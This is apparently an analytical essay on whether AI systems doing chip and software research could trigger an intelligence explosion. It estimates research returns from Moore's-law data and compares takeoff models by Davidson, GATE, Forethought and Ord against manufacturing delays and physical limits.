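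The speed-based version of the claim can therefore survive the historical test only if most of the additional research effort since 1971 achieved next to nothing. Yudkowsky suspects something like this of many sciences. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input, meaning that adding researchers brings less than proportional gains, and another that found only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows. Both findings would favour a low λ and a small β, but they come from studies of research in general and do not show that λ in chip research is as low as 0.1.

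Solomonoff's version, by contrast, counts people and machines alike, so it has to use the λ that fits human researchers.

### How much weight the data can bear

The figure of 18 depends heavily on which firms one counts. The blog Nintil reexamined the paper's data and found that Intel spends far more on research than any other company in the dataset. Without adjusting for inflation, Intel's research budget grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while AMD's grew 2.4-fold. Some of the decline in productivity could therefore reflect one large company becoming less efficient. But AMD stopped making its own chips and now uses the factories of Taiwan's TSMC, so its budget leaves out a large part of the research its products depend on. AMD may also have benefited from what Intel had learned.

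Nintil tried to get around this by counting only TSMC and the equipment makers, since those companies work on fitting more transistors into a given space and leave chip design to others. Their research input, measured against wages, still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil takes this as agreement with the narrower estimate by Bloom and colleagues, also eightfold, but that rise took 43 years rather than 20, so Nintil's figure implies an r less than half as high.

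| Research input counted | Period | Rise | Proportionality would cut a two-year doubling time to | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research by chip makers and suppliers (Bloom and colleagues) | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 41 days | 5.2 |
| Semiconductor research only (Bloom and colleagues) | 1971–2014 | 8-fold | 3 months | 7.2 |
| TSMC and equipment makers (Nintil) | 1995–2015 | 8-fold | 3 months | 3.3 |

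Dividing research spending by wages is supposed to correct for changes in talent, because weaker researchers should earn less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay follows talent so closely. In 1976 Hewlett-Packard paid Steve Wozniak, who was about to co-found Apple, $25,000 a year, only 22% more than the average man with a four-year degree. If the best engineers left chips for software after the 1970s, the industry might have needed many ordinary engineers to replace each one, and this would have appeared as a large increase in research, even after adjusting for wages.

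They calculate how large such errors would have to be in total. They halve the 8-fold estimate to allow for research on other uses of semiconductors, such as sensors and solar cells. They then divide by four for a supposed loss of talent, which leaves no increase. Finally, they divide by two again because large old companies may be less productive. On these assumptions, research has become twice as productive.

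This would restore Bostrom's premise of constant effort and the case for β = 0. But Guzey and colleagues offer the calculation only to show that the estimate is fragile. They call it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues asked in reply whether anyone believes that the same effective number of researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. The proportionality assumption holds only if the corrections cancel the whole increase in researchers. If even a twofold increase remains, the doubling time should have fallen by half to a year, but it did not fall that far.

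Counting only people and money also creates an error in the other direction, because it leaves out improvements in the tools they worked with. Guzey and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues decided against studying gene sequencing partly because cheaper computers had contributed so much to it, although computers are just as necessary in a modern chip factory. If the pace responds to computing tools with an exponent of 0.05, as Intel's budget suggested, and to everything else with an exponent of 0.95, then growth in design computing of about 35% a year raises the growth of total input from 6.7% to about 8% a year. This lowers r from 5.2 to 4.3.

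A delay between research and its results doesn't change the estimate of r as long as research input grew at a steady rate. If every discovery takes ten years to reach a chip, the relevant inputs for 1971 and 2014 are those of 1961 and 2004, and the ratio between them is still 18. The delay becomes a serious problem only when input growth speeds up or slows down, and those are the periods needed to estimate λ and β separately.

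Research spending may be a result of progress as well as a cause, which makes r harder to estimate. Better chips bring in more revenue, and companies spend part of it on research. Spending and efficiency could then rise together even if the extra research achieved little, and the ratio of their growth rates would depend more on the market for chips than on r.

Intel may instead have spent whatever it took to keep Moore's law on schedule, as Yudkowsky suggested. In that case effort rose just enough to offset the growing difficulty, and the ratio of growth rates still gives the right r. But comparing the pace of progress with the level of spending would give a misleading λ of zero, because the pace never varied.

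Erdil and colleagues report this kind of failure in practice. They propose that, at a minimum, an equation that includes a measure of research input should fit the data significantly better than one with λ = 0, in which input has no effect. Often no available measure meets this standard. They attribute part of the problem to uncertainty about what to count, since a narrow measure can grow much faster than a broad one while a field is young.

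They also work out how much data the equation requires. It has three unknown numbers, a, λ and β, so even with perfect measurements, estimating them would require efficiency at four or more dates and the input between those dates. Random variation raises the requirement. A steady rise in transistors and a steady rise in spending contain little more information than two growth rates, however many years they cover, so forty-three years of Moore's law are less informative than they seem.

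Erdil and colleagues show that dividing one growth rate by the other approximates r well when input rises throughout and λ is large enough, but can mislead when λ is small. The hypothetical cases below show the size of the error. In each, research input rises 18-fold over 43 years and the doubling time starts at two years.

| λ | β | True r | Doubling time after 43 years | r estimated from average growth rates |
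|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 2.0 years | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | no upper limit | 1.5 years | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 2.8 years | 4.3 |

The estimates are close together, although the true values are very different. In the last case, the industry is still slowing down after four decades, and dividing the average growth rates gives an estimate of r more than twice the true value. The slower progress in CPUs since 2005 could be an early sign of such a case, or it could reflect the end of Dennard scaling.

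## Calculating what follows when computers do the research

Hardware became harder to improve as it advanced, and the doubling time stayed near two years only because research input kept growing. That growth takes more hiring and more money when people do the research, but better hardware is enough to supply it when computers do. Progress can therefore accelerate even if its rate is not strictly proportional to research input, provided that the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty.

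### The condition for acceleration

The equation used to test the historical record allows for both effects:

(dx/dt)/x = a·c^λ·x^(−β)

Suppose that machines do all the research on a constant yearly budget. When hardware efficiency x doubles, the budget buys twice as much computation and runs twice as many machine researchers, so research input c rises in step with x. If both start at 1, then c = x and the equation becomes

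dx/dt = a·x^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now a·x^(λ−β), which rises as hardware improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, a doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research and makes each further percentage gain 15% harder. Progress becomes 1.74 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 57% as long as the previous one. If λ equals β, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the last, although progress never stops.

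Historical estimates of r cluster around 5, well above this threshold. With machine researchers, research input would grow as fast as efficiency, about five times the rate needed to keep the doubling time constant.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, generalize the condition to systems with many feedback loops. They trace every route by which better technology affects the rate of new improvements. Each link in a route has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each route and add the products. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates without outside help. Here, one route runs directly from the level of hardware to its rate of improvement, with an elasticity of 1 − β. The other runs through the machine researchers and contributes λ. The total is 1 + λ −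 β, the exponent in the equation above.

The result depends on machines replacing researchers completely, because otherwise research input would stop keeping pace with hardware. It also requires constant spending after inflation and no shortage of other inputs, such as experiments or factory time, which don't get cheaper just because computation does.

Setting c equal to x also assumes that all computation is bought at the latest price, as if the newest machines were rented. Solomonoff instead assumes that machines are bought and kept, so much of the fleet is out of date. Solving the equations for that case gives a growth rate that, for large x, scales as x to the power (λ − β)/(1 + λ) instead of λ − β. With λ = 1, this halves the exponent and weakens the feedback. The exponent keeps the same sign, so r must still exceed 1 for the growth rate to rise with x.

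### Why the same r allows very different dates

Integrating the equation gives

x = [1 − a(λ − β)t]^(−1/(λ−β))

which becomes infinite at T = 1/(a(λ − β)). For a two-year doubling time at the start, a is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347. The date marks where the equation must fail, so the table also gives the time to a thousandfold improvement, which is easier to imagine happening.

| λ | β | r | First doubling | Thousandfold improvement | Infinity (T) |
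|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no feedback | | | 2 years | 20 years | never |
| 1 | 0 | no upper limit | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.5 years | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.7 years | 6.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | 1.9 years | 15 years | 36 years |

If λ stays at 1, dropping the assumption of strict proportionality delays the infinity only slightly. A β of 0.2, which contradicts that assumption and fits four decades of Moore's law, delays it by about nine months.

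The last three rows have the same r and so fit a steady historical trend equally well, but their dates differ by a factor of ten. Rewriting the formula as T = 1/(aλ(1 − 1/r)) shows why. With λ = 1, raising r from 3.3 to 7.2, the lowest and highest values from the different counts of chip research, shortens T only from 4.1 years to 3.4. Halving λ with r fixed doubles T. Once r, the ratio that economists can measure best, is well above 1, it has little effect on the date, which depends largely on the exponent λ, which they can hardly measure at all.

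The calculation above assumes that better hardware is used to run more researchers. If better hardware instead made the same number of researchers faster, their speed would count in full, as in Yudkowsky's argument, and T would be 1/(a(1 − β)). The last three rows would then give 3.6, 3.2 and 2.9 years. The order reverses because a low λ implies a low β when r is fixed. Someone who thinks that large research teams mostly duplicate work should therefore expect slow progress from more machine researchers and rapid progress from faster ones. Hardware trends suggest that the gains will come mainly from more researchers, the slower case, since the single-task speed that a dollar buys has improved very little since 2015.

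The number of machine researchers at the start also matters. The table assumes that they initially match the human workforce, which numbers in the thousands at leading AI companies, but they might greatly outnumber it from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, a single leading AI developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

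Multiplying the initial research input by some factor divides T by that factor raised to the power λ. If machines began with a thousand times the human input, T would fall from 7.2 years to 12 weeks for λ = 0.5, but only from 36 years to 18 for λ = 0.1. For λ = 1 and β = 0.2, it would fall to about 31 hours. No chip factory could work that fast, so for large jumps in research input the equation is useful mainly for showing that something other than research would limit the pace of progress.

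### Davidson's estimate for hardware

The best-known model of this kind, from Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), estimates how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. It defines r as the number of times hardware efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. When yearly input grows at a constant percentage rate for long enough, cumulative input grows at the same rate, and Davidson's r equals the ratio used here.

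| Period | r | Doubling time of computation per dollar | Doubling time of cumulative research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 1.1 years | 8.2 years |
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 1.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 3.0 years | 12.8 years |
| 2006–2022 (GPUs) | 5.2 | 2.5 years | 12.8 years |

Davidson chose the GPU figure, 5.2, as his central estimate, though he described his numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The figure matches the ratio from the 18-fold rise in chip research partly by luck. Bloom and colleagues compared that rise with transistor counts, while Davidson compared computation per dollar with a narrower series of research spending, most of which he took from them. The data behind his other rows are sparse, because he read hardware efficiency off an earlier forecast at only three dates. He also adjusted spending for inflation but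 not for researchers' wages, so part of any real pay rise counts as extra research and lowers r.

By Davidson's estimate of r, human research alone could greatly accelerate hardware progress. He expected governments and companies to invest heavily in hardware once they recognised what AI could earn, and guessed that yearly research spending could then grow by 17% a year, up from about 4% or 5%. Multiplying by his r of 5.2 gives a growth rate of 88% a year for hardware efficiency, or a doubling about every nine months. But growth in cumulative research takes time to catch up with a jump in the growth of yearly spending, and he put the delay at more than ten years. Anyone who sees hardware progress accelerate during a spending boom will therefore have to separate the effect of the money from the effect of machine researchers.

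To allow for duplicated work, Davidson's model raises research output to the power λ = 0.7. With an r of 5.2, this gives a β of about 0.13 and a T of 5.1 years. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* on LessWrong includes one contributor's objection that the exponent's name, the parallelisation penalty, suggests a loss from people working at the same time, while the mathematics applies it to everything the research sector produces. That sector uses equipment and computation as well as people, so a λ estimated from headcounts might not apply to it.

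The model's headline result covers an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for this period, while Open Philanthropy, which published the report, gives 3 years. In the model, investment rises and software improves during those years. The period ends roughly where this section's calculation begins, with machines able to do all of the research.

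### Why GATE's values give 46 years

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI could change the world economy, has the same equation at its core. It writes H for the operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides and uses yearly research spending I as the research input:

(dH/dt)/H = θ·I^0.14·H^(−0.0769)

The constant θ makes hardware efficiency grow by 27.5% a year at the start. With λ = 0.14 and β = 0.0769, T is 46 years if the initial doubling time is two years, or 58 years at the model's slower initial growth rate.

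Neither number is a forecast by the model, because the formula assumes a constant budget that buys ever more machine researchers. In the model's simulations, research input is money, which grows as AI automates work and the economy expands. The 46-year figure is still worth explaining, because the same two values imply an r of only 1.8, although *GATE* cites Davidson's 5.2 as its source for hardware returns.

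The difference arises because the calculation of λ includes a factor of 0.35 that the calculation of β omits. Both start from 0.4, a value that Erdil and colleagues estimated for human work on the chess program Stockfish, for which the best data existed. The calculation of λ multiplies this by 0.35 to convert money into labour, which gives 0.14. The conversion means that doubling a research budget raises the labour input by only about 27%. The calculation of β divides the unadjusted 0.4 by 5.2 to get 0.0769.

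Applying it to both would be more consistent, since Davidson's 5.2 already relates money to efficiency. That would make β 0.027 and T about 26 years. But when machines do the research, there is a good reason to leave it out altogether. Skilled people are scarce, so doubling the budget presumably buys less than twice as much human research, whereas doubling the computation runs twice as many copies of a program. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.0769, T is about 9 years.

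*GATE* defends its simple treatment of research spending partly by arguing that users who believe in human bottlenecks can lower λ to get more conservative results. The model allows λ to range from 0.0625 to 1. With the central β, the bottom of that range puts r below 1 and eliminates the acceleration.

The model also caps hardware efficiency, and growth slows in proportion to the number of factors of ten left before the limit. In the central estimate, the limit is 100,000 times the starting level, or five factors of ten away. After a tenfold improvement, four of the five factors remain, so the growth rate is 80% of what it would be without the cap. After a hundredfold improvement, it is 60%.

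With the central values, the feedback is too weak to overcome the cap. A tenfold improvement raises the growth rate by 16%, but the cap then cuts that rate by a fifth, leaving progress slower than before. So in the constant-budget loop, these values produce a gradual slowdown from the first year instead of an explosion after 46 years. With λ = 0.4, a tenfold improvement would double the growth rate before the cap applied. Progress would speed up until hardware was about 4,500 times as efficient as at the start and its efficiency was doubling every six months, then slow down.

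The table shows how long a thousandfold improvement takes with and without the cap, starting from a two-year doubling time.

| Source of the values | λ | β | Infinity without a cap | Thousandfold without a cap | Thousandfold with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback from hardware | | | never | 20 years | 30 years |
| GATE's central values | 0.14 | 0.077 | 46 years | 16 years | 24 years |
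| Wage conversion in both exponents | 0.14 | 0.027 | 26 years | 14 years | 20 years |
| Wage conversion in neither | 0.4 | 0.077 | 9 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Davidson's penalty with r = 5.2 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 5.1 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| No duplication, r = 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.6 years | 3.6 years | 4.1 years |

The cap keeps every result finite, but it hardly delays the first thousandfold improvement when λ is large. Physical limits are therefore a much stronger argument against an infinite outcome than against a few years of very rapid progress.

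The cap is itself a rough estimate. *GATE* combines an estimate of the best energy efficiency ordinary chip technology could reach with an optimistic electricity price of one cent per kilowatt-hour, then spreads the cost of the hardware over ten years. The energy figure is for 4-bit operations, but the starting point is the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100. Using 16-bit operations for both would make the cap about ten times lower. The permitted range, from a thousand to ten million times the starting level, is wide enough to cover this error.

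Neither the formula nor the cap accounts for growth in the number of chips. Davidson used the growth of chip makers, wartime munitions production and factory construction times to estimate that world chip output might grow by about 22% a year if money were no obstacle. If the number of machines available for hardware research grew at that rate while their efficiency also rose, T would fall from 46 years to about 28 for GATE's central values without the cap, and from 9 years to 6.6 with λ = 0.4. Growth in chip production can thus make up for a good deal of weakness in research, but only while people or machines keep building factories at that pace.

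### Software has lower returns and a faster loop

Machine researchers could also improve the software they run on. More efficient software lets the same computers do the work of more researchers, so the same equation applies, with x as software efficiency. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this case with the stock of computers held fixed. It estimates that the efficiency of language models, both in training and in use, doubles about every six months, and that this is probably faster than research input grows, which would put r above 1.

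Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill have since found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. These estimates leave a much smaller margin for error than the one for hardware, which would have to be five times too high for the true value to be below 1. At the lower end of the software range, an error of less than a fifth would be enough.

Software could still accelerate sooner than hardware because it already improves faster. With λ = 1 and a six-month doubling time, the formula reaches infinity after 4.3 years if r is 1.2 and after 1.5 years if r is 1.9, compared with 3.6 years for hardware with an r of 5. Using Ho and Whitfill's values, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They focus on software partly because developers can use a better AI system to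 work on the next one almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction first.

The wage conversion in *GATE* has a more serious effect here. The software parameters start from an r of 1.25, which gives β = 0.4/1.25 = 0.32. Lowering λ from 0.4 to 0.14 then reduces the implied r to 0.44. Whether software progress speeds up or fades in the constant-budget loop with machine researchers would therefore depend on an assumption about how much human labour a research budget buys.

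Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single r leaves out half of the problem. It treats research as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. He divides research into tasks that complement each other, some of which only people can do at first. Better AI then helps in two ways. It gets more work out of each computer on tasks that AI can already do, which he calls efficiency, and it takes over more of the tasks, which he calls capability. An explosion requires the returns to both to exceed 1:

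r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here η measures how quickly efficiency rises as AI technology improves, μ measures how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. The smaller return determines the outcome, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to spread a fixed amount of work over more and more tasks.

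Tadepalli estimates the return to capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return to efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both central values meet the condition for an explosion, but only 49% of his simulations produce one. The main uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

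He holds the stock of computers fixed, so his percentages don't measure the effect of hardware, but his condition still helps show what the hardware argument requires. Cheaper chips, like more efficient software, let machine researchers do more work on tasks that machines can already do, but don't by themselves give a program a new ability. A hardware loop that starts before machines can do every research task easily passes the efficiency test, with an r of about 5, but then stalls unless something else keeps adding to the machines' abilities. The assumption that machines fully replace researchers therefore takes the place of his second condition.

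Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop is already strong enough, with today's partial automation, to sustain an acceleration by itself. They estimate that this would require a one-point rise in a common index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop is too weak, though there is evidence that it has been getting stronger.

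Machines would probably work on hardware and software at the same time. If research input is the product of hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and machines do all the research on both, progress accelerates whenever their r values add up to more than 1. Hardware with an r of 5 would therefore produce acceleration even if software had reached its limits, and software could also produce it if hardware stopped improving. Forethought similarly says that its analysis, which holds hardware fixed, may understate the chance of an explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his co-authors have since found that fast enough automation of research in both areas could in principle cause an explosion even while some tasks remain hard to automate.

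### Objections to the models

Critics of these models often point out that the returns will not stay constant, because chips are approaching the limits of current technology, so an r estimated from past data may be too high for the future. Davidson replies that his model already accounts for this in two ways, because each doubling takes more research than the last and r falls towards zero as hardware nears its physical limits. He adds that a new kind of hardware might improve faster than the present one. This is a fair reply, but it makes the model's forecasts depend on where the limits are, which he did not investigate in detail.

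A second complaint is that nobody has tested the models against events. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer of Davidson's work suggests starting his model in 2012 to see how well it predicts the following decade, and looking for surprising predictions that could be checked within a few years. Davidson made one such prediction about hardware. Because research spending was growing more slowly than it once had, he expected computation per dollar to improve more and more slowly during the 2020s, until investment surged. Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips in 2023–2025 shows no such slowdown, but Epoch measures efficiency differently from the data Davidson used, and the surge may have begun by then. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading AI companies are now investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo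 programme combined.

The same reviewer thought the model could be too cautious about software. The model multiplies hardware by software, so it assumes a better algorithm helps by the same factor on every computer. In one comparison of two kinds of neural network, the newer kind's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Extending that pattern from 10^24 operations to 10^36 would make the newer kind about 150 times more valuable than the model assumes. *GATE* has the same weakness and lists it among its limitations.

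The reviewer also asked whether the generation time, the delay between inventing something and using it, would shrink towards zero, as it must to produce an infinity. Davidson concedes that his measures of AI's economic impact leave out various delays and considers his framework more reliable for AI's abilities. Forethought considers two related obstacles to its software loop: the computation that experiments require and the months it takes to train a new system. It replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient, so the delays could shrink as progress speeds up. That answer is more convincing for software than for hardware, where a better algorithm doesn't shorten the time a factory needs to process a wafer.

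In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) challenges the use of a constant exponent λ. A constant λ, however small, means that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In his example, today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them worked on it, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. At any given time, existing tools for dividing and coordinating work limit how much research is useful.

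Better technology can raise the ceiling, and in Trammell's analysis the outcome depends on how quickly it does so. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research input, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting a continuing acceleration. For example, if the amount of research hardware that developers can use grows only with the square root of hardware efficiency, then with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, T rises from 3.6 years to 9.6. With β above 0.5 instead, there would be no acceleration, even though r could be almost 2.

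Historical data can't be used to determine how high the ceiling is, because human research has probably never grown fast enough to reach it. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint. He also expects machines to raise the ceiling considerably when they take over the research, since they can share code and results without years of training. Faster researchers would avoid part of the problem, because they would finish each step in a sequence sooner.

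He proposes measuring the effect directly by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how far they get in a fixed time. Because every group would start from the same point, differences between them would reflect duplication and poor coordination, not the rising difficulty of the problem. This would separate λ from β, which is not possible using the record of forty years of steady growth in chips. But a λ measured for training language models might still be wrong for designing and manufacturing hardware.

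## Checking for delays and scarce inputs that research compute cannot replace

In the equations for machine researchers, hardware improves as soon as someone works out how to improve it. In practice, someone then has to make the new chips, sometimes with equipment and factories that don't exist yet. More research compute can help design those factories, but it can't replace them.

### From a better design to more computation

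The delay between designing a better chip and using it depends on whether the chip needs a new manufacturing process. A better circuit for an existing process can go straight to a working factory. There, a wafer (the thin disc of silicon on which chips are made) typically spends about three months going through more than a thousand steps if the chips are advanced. The chips must then be packaged, tested and installed in a data centre. Even if AI systems did the design work instantly, each new chip would still take several months to arrive.

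A new process takes much longer, because engineers have to find out how new materials and structures behave. Simulation narrows the options, but they still have to make wafers and measure them. If a team needed ten full runs, each building on the results of the last, three-month runs would take two and a half years even if the team needed no time between runs. Engineers save time by running only the steps they want to test and by trying many variants at once, but they still need the results of one run to decide what to try in the next. Trammell calls this property serial depth in his discussion of AI experiments, where more resources allow more sequences of experiments to run in parallel but don't shorten any one sequence.

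A process that works in the laboratory isn't yet ready for mass production. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), TSMC plans trial production with its A14 process in 2027 and mass production in 2028.

The factory also needs equipment that very few companies can supply. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and for it to build more, its specialised suppliers would have to expand too. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses designing a successor to this technique as his example of a feedback loop that takes decades.

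A new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring up to full output, according to C. C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the industry's largest builder. SemiWiki quotes him as telling investors this in April 2026. He was answering questions about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make chips in Texas, so he had some reason to stress the difficulty. But TSMC's own record supports his estimate, since it began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started commercial production there in the last quarter of 2024, as Focus Taiwan reported.

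These steps overlap because companies start building a factory before they finish developing the process it will use, so chips could keep to a two-year doubling time even though each factory takes three to five years. But overlap doesn't help with capacity that nobody has ordered. TSMC raised its capital spending from about $40 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026. On Wei's figures, a factory begun in 2026 will reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

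### The rising cost of a leading factory

TSMC has budgeted $65 billion for its first three factories in Arizona, about $22 billion each. It later pledged another $100 billion for three more factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B as C.C. Wei outlines long-term capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports a further $100 billion in July 2026. These totals don't show how fast the cost of a single factory is rising, because they cover different numbers and kinds of buildings. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years.

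If hardware efficiency doubles every two years, the cost of a factory therefore doubles with every second doubling of efficiency. Nobody knows whether the cost rises with time or with how advanced the technology is. If it rises with the technology, hardware a thousand times as efficient would need factories about 32 times as expensive, or roughly $700 billion each. At TSMC's 2026 rate of spending, a company would need about 13 years to pay for one. The factory's chips would also provide far more computation, so each operation could still be very cheap. But a constant budget, which the calculations for machine researchers assume, would no longer buy new factories often enough to sustain the loop.

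Faster progress also leaves less time to earn back the cost of a factory. Spread over five years of production, a $22 billion factory costs $4.4 billion a year. If a better one replaced it after six months, it would cost $44 billion a year. Owners can reduce this cost by keeping old factories running and moving some of the equipment to new ones. Even so, computation per dollar would improve more slowly than the technology.

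### How fixed work limits the benefit of faster research

Suppose each generation of chips takes two years, and a fifth of that time, or 4.8 months, goes into steps that no amount of research compute can shorten. The table shows what happens as researchers get faster.

| Speed of research | Research time | Fixed work | Whole cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2 months | 4.8 months | 24 months | 1 |
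| 2 | 9.6 months | 4.8 months | 14.4 months | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 months | 4.8 months | 6.7 months | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.2 months | 4.8 months | 5.0 months | 4.8 |
| infinite | 0 | 4.8 months | 4.8 months | 5 |

In general, if a share f of the cycle's time is fixed and the rest of the work goes s times as fast, the whole cycle goes 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times as fast, which cannot exceed 1/f. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

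The share isn't entirely fixed, because computation can replace some physical work. A good enough simulation saves a run of wafers. Trammell makes a similar point about his robot factory, where an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes in parallel. How far such substitution can go matters a great deal, and small changes reveal little about it. Compare two ways in which research c and experiments e might combine to produce progress, both starting at 1:

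- c^0.8 · e^0.2, where extra research can always make up for a lack of experiments
- 1/(0.8/c + 0.2/e), where it can do so only up to a point

A 1% increase in research raises output by the same amount in both formulas. If experiments stay the same, doubling research multiplies output by 1.74 in the first formula and 1.67 in the second, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real data. A thousandfold increase in research multiplies output by 251 in the first and by slightly less than five in the second.

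Economists call the inputs in the second formula complements. Cunningham and colleagues use the same kind of equation for two algorithms that are both necessary and whose compute requirements are added together. If AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency rises quickly at first and then stalls, because nearly all the compute still required is for the other algorithm. They call this a growth spurt and note that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable.

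In the long run, output grows only as fast as the scarce input. Once research is abundant, output in the second formula is about five times the number of experiments, so if experiments increase by 10% a year, effective research input also ends up growing by 10% a year. With a return to research effort of 5, hardware efficiency would then settle at a doubling time of about a year and a half. That is only slightly faster than the trend under human researchers, although progress could be much faster for a period before then.

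*GATE* instead models the difficulty of expanding production with adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to add computing capacity quickly. This is reasonable for ordinary investment booms, when a company can often pay extra for faster delivery. But adjustment costs don't impose a minimum time, because a rich enough buyer can pay any finite cost.

### Ord's theorem on generation time

Ord's paper shows how a minimum time for each step affects an intelligence explosion. Most models of an explosion use continuous equations, but Ord objects that real feedback loops proceed in steps. Developers have to finish a chip or train an AI system before it can contribute to its successor.

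He lets Aₙ stand for the capability of a system after n rounds and Tₙ for the generation time of round n. Capability reaches infinity at a definite date only if two conditions both hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total
- capability eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds only a finite amount. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many rounds can't exceed it. If the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no ceiling, the system completes infinitely many rounds within a finite time and passes every level of capability.

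For a singularity to occur, the generation time must approach zero fast enough that all the rounds fit into a finite time. Ord compares two extreme cases. In one, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability by 2^A, a factor that becomes enormous. The total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit, so there is no singularity. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to capability. These times add up to a finite total, so capability becomes infinite at a definite date, even though each round achieves less than the one before.

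The stepwise halving example that Ord credits to Solomonoff passes this test because it assumes that every round takes half as long as the last. Ord considers the example instructive but impractical, partly because each new generation of chips takes time to produce.

His theorem also explains why a falling doubling time is poor evidence of an approaching singularity. The doubling time combines how long a round takes with how much it achieves:

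doubling time = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁)

Suppose every round takes exactly a year, and successive rounds multiply hardware efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, halving each round as in the original argument. Efficiency rises almost 33,000-fold in four years, but it can never become infinite because each round still takes a year.

Ord therefore suggests it may be good policy to require leading AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on how the process behaves at levels nobody has reached. For example, if growth rose from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, many models would predict a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by the same amount each month, growth would be faster than exponential and still finite at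 every date.

### A chip cycle with a minimum length

In the two-year chip cycle with 4.8 months of fixed work, suppose each generation doubles hardware efficiency and so halves the time the remaining work takes. The cycles then last 24, 14.4, 9.6, 7.2 and 6 months, approaching 4.8 but never falling below it. Progress speeds up for several generations and then settles into exponential growth, with efficiency rising more than fivefold a year. The table shows how long it takes to reach a given number of doublings.

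| Share of the first cycle that is fixed | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Doubling time in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.9 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | falls to zero |
| a fifth | 5.1 years | 7.2 years | 11.2 years | 4.8 months |
| a half | 6.9 years | 12 years | 22 years | 12 months |
| all of it | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 24 months |

The fixed work has little effect on the first few doublings but a large effect on later ones, so the first two rows would be hard to distinguish using only the first five doublings.

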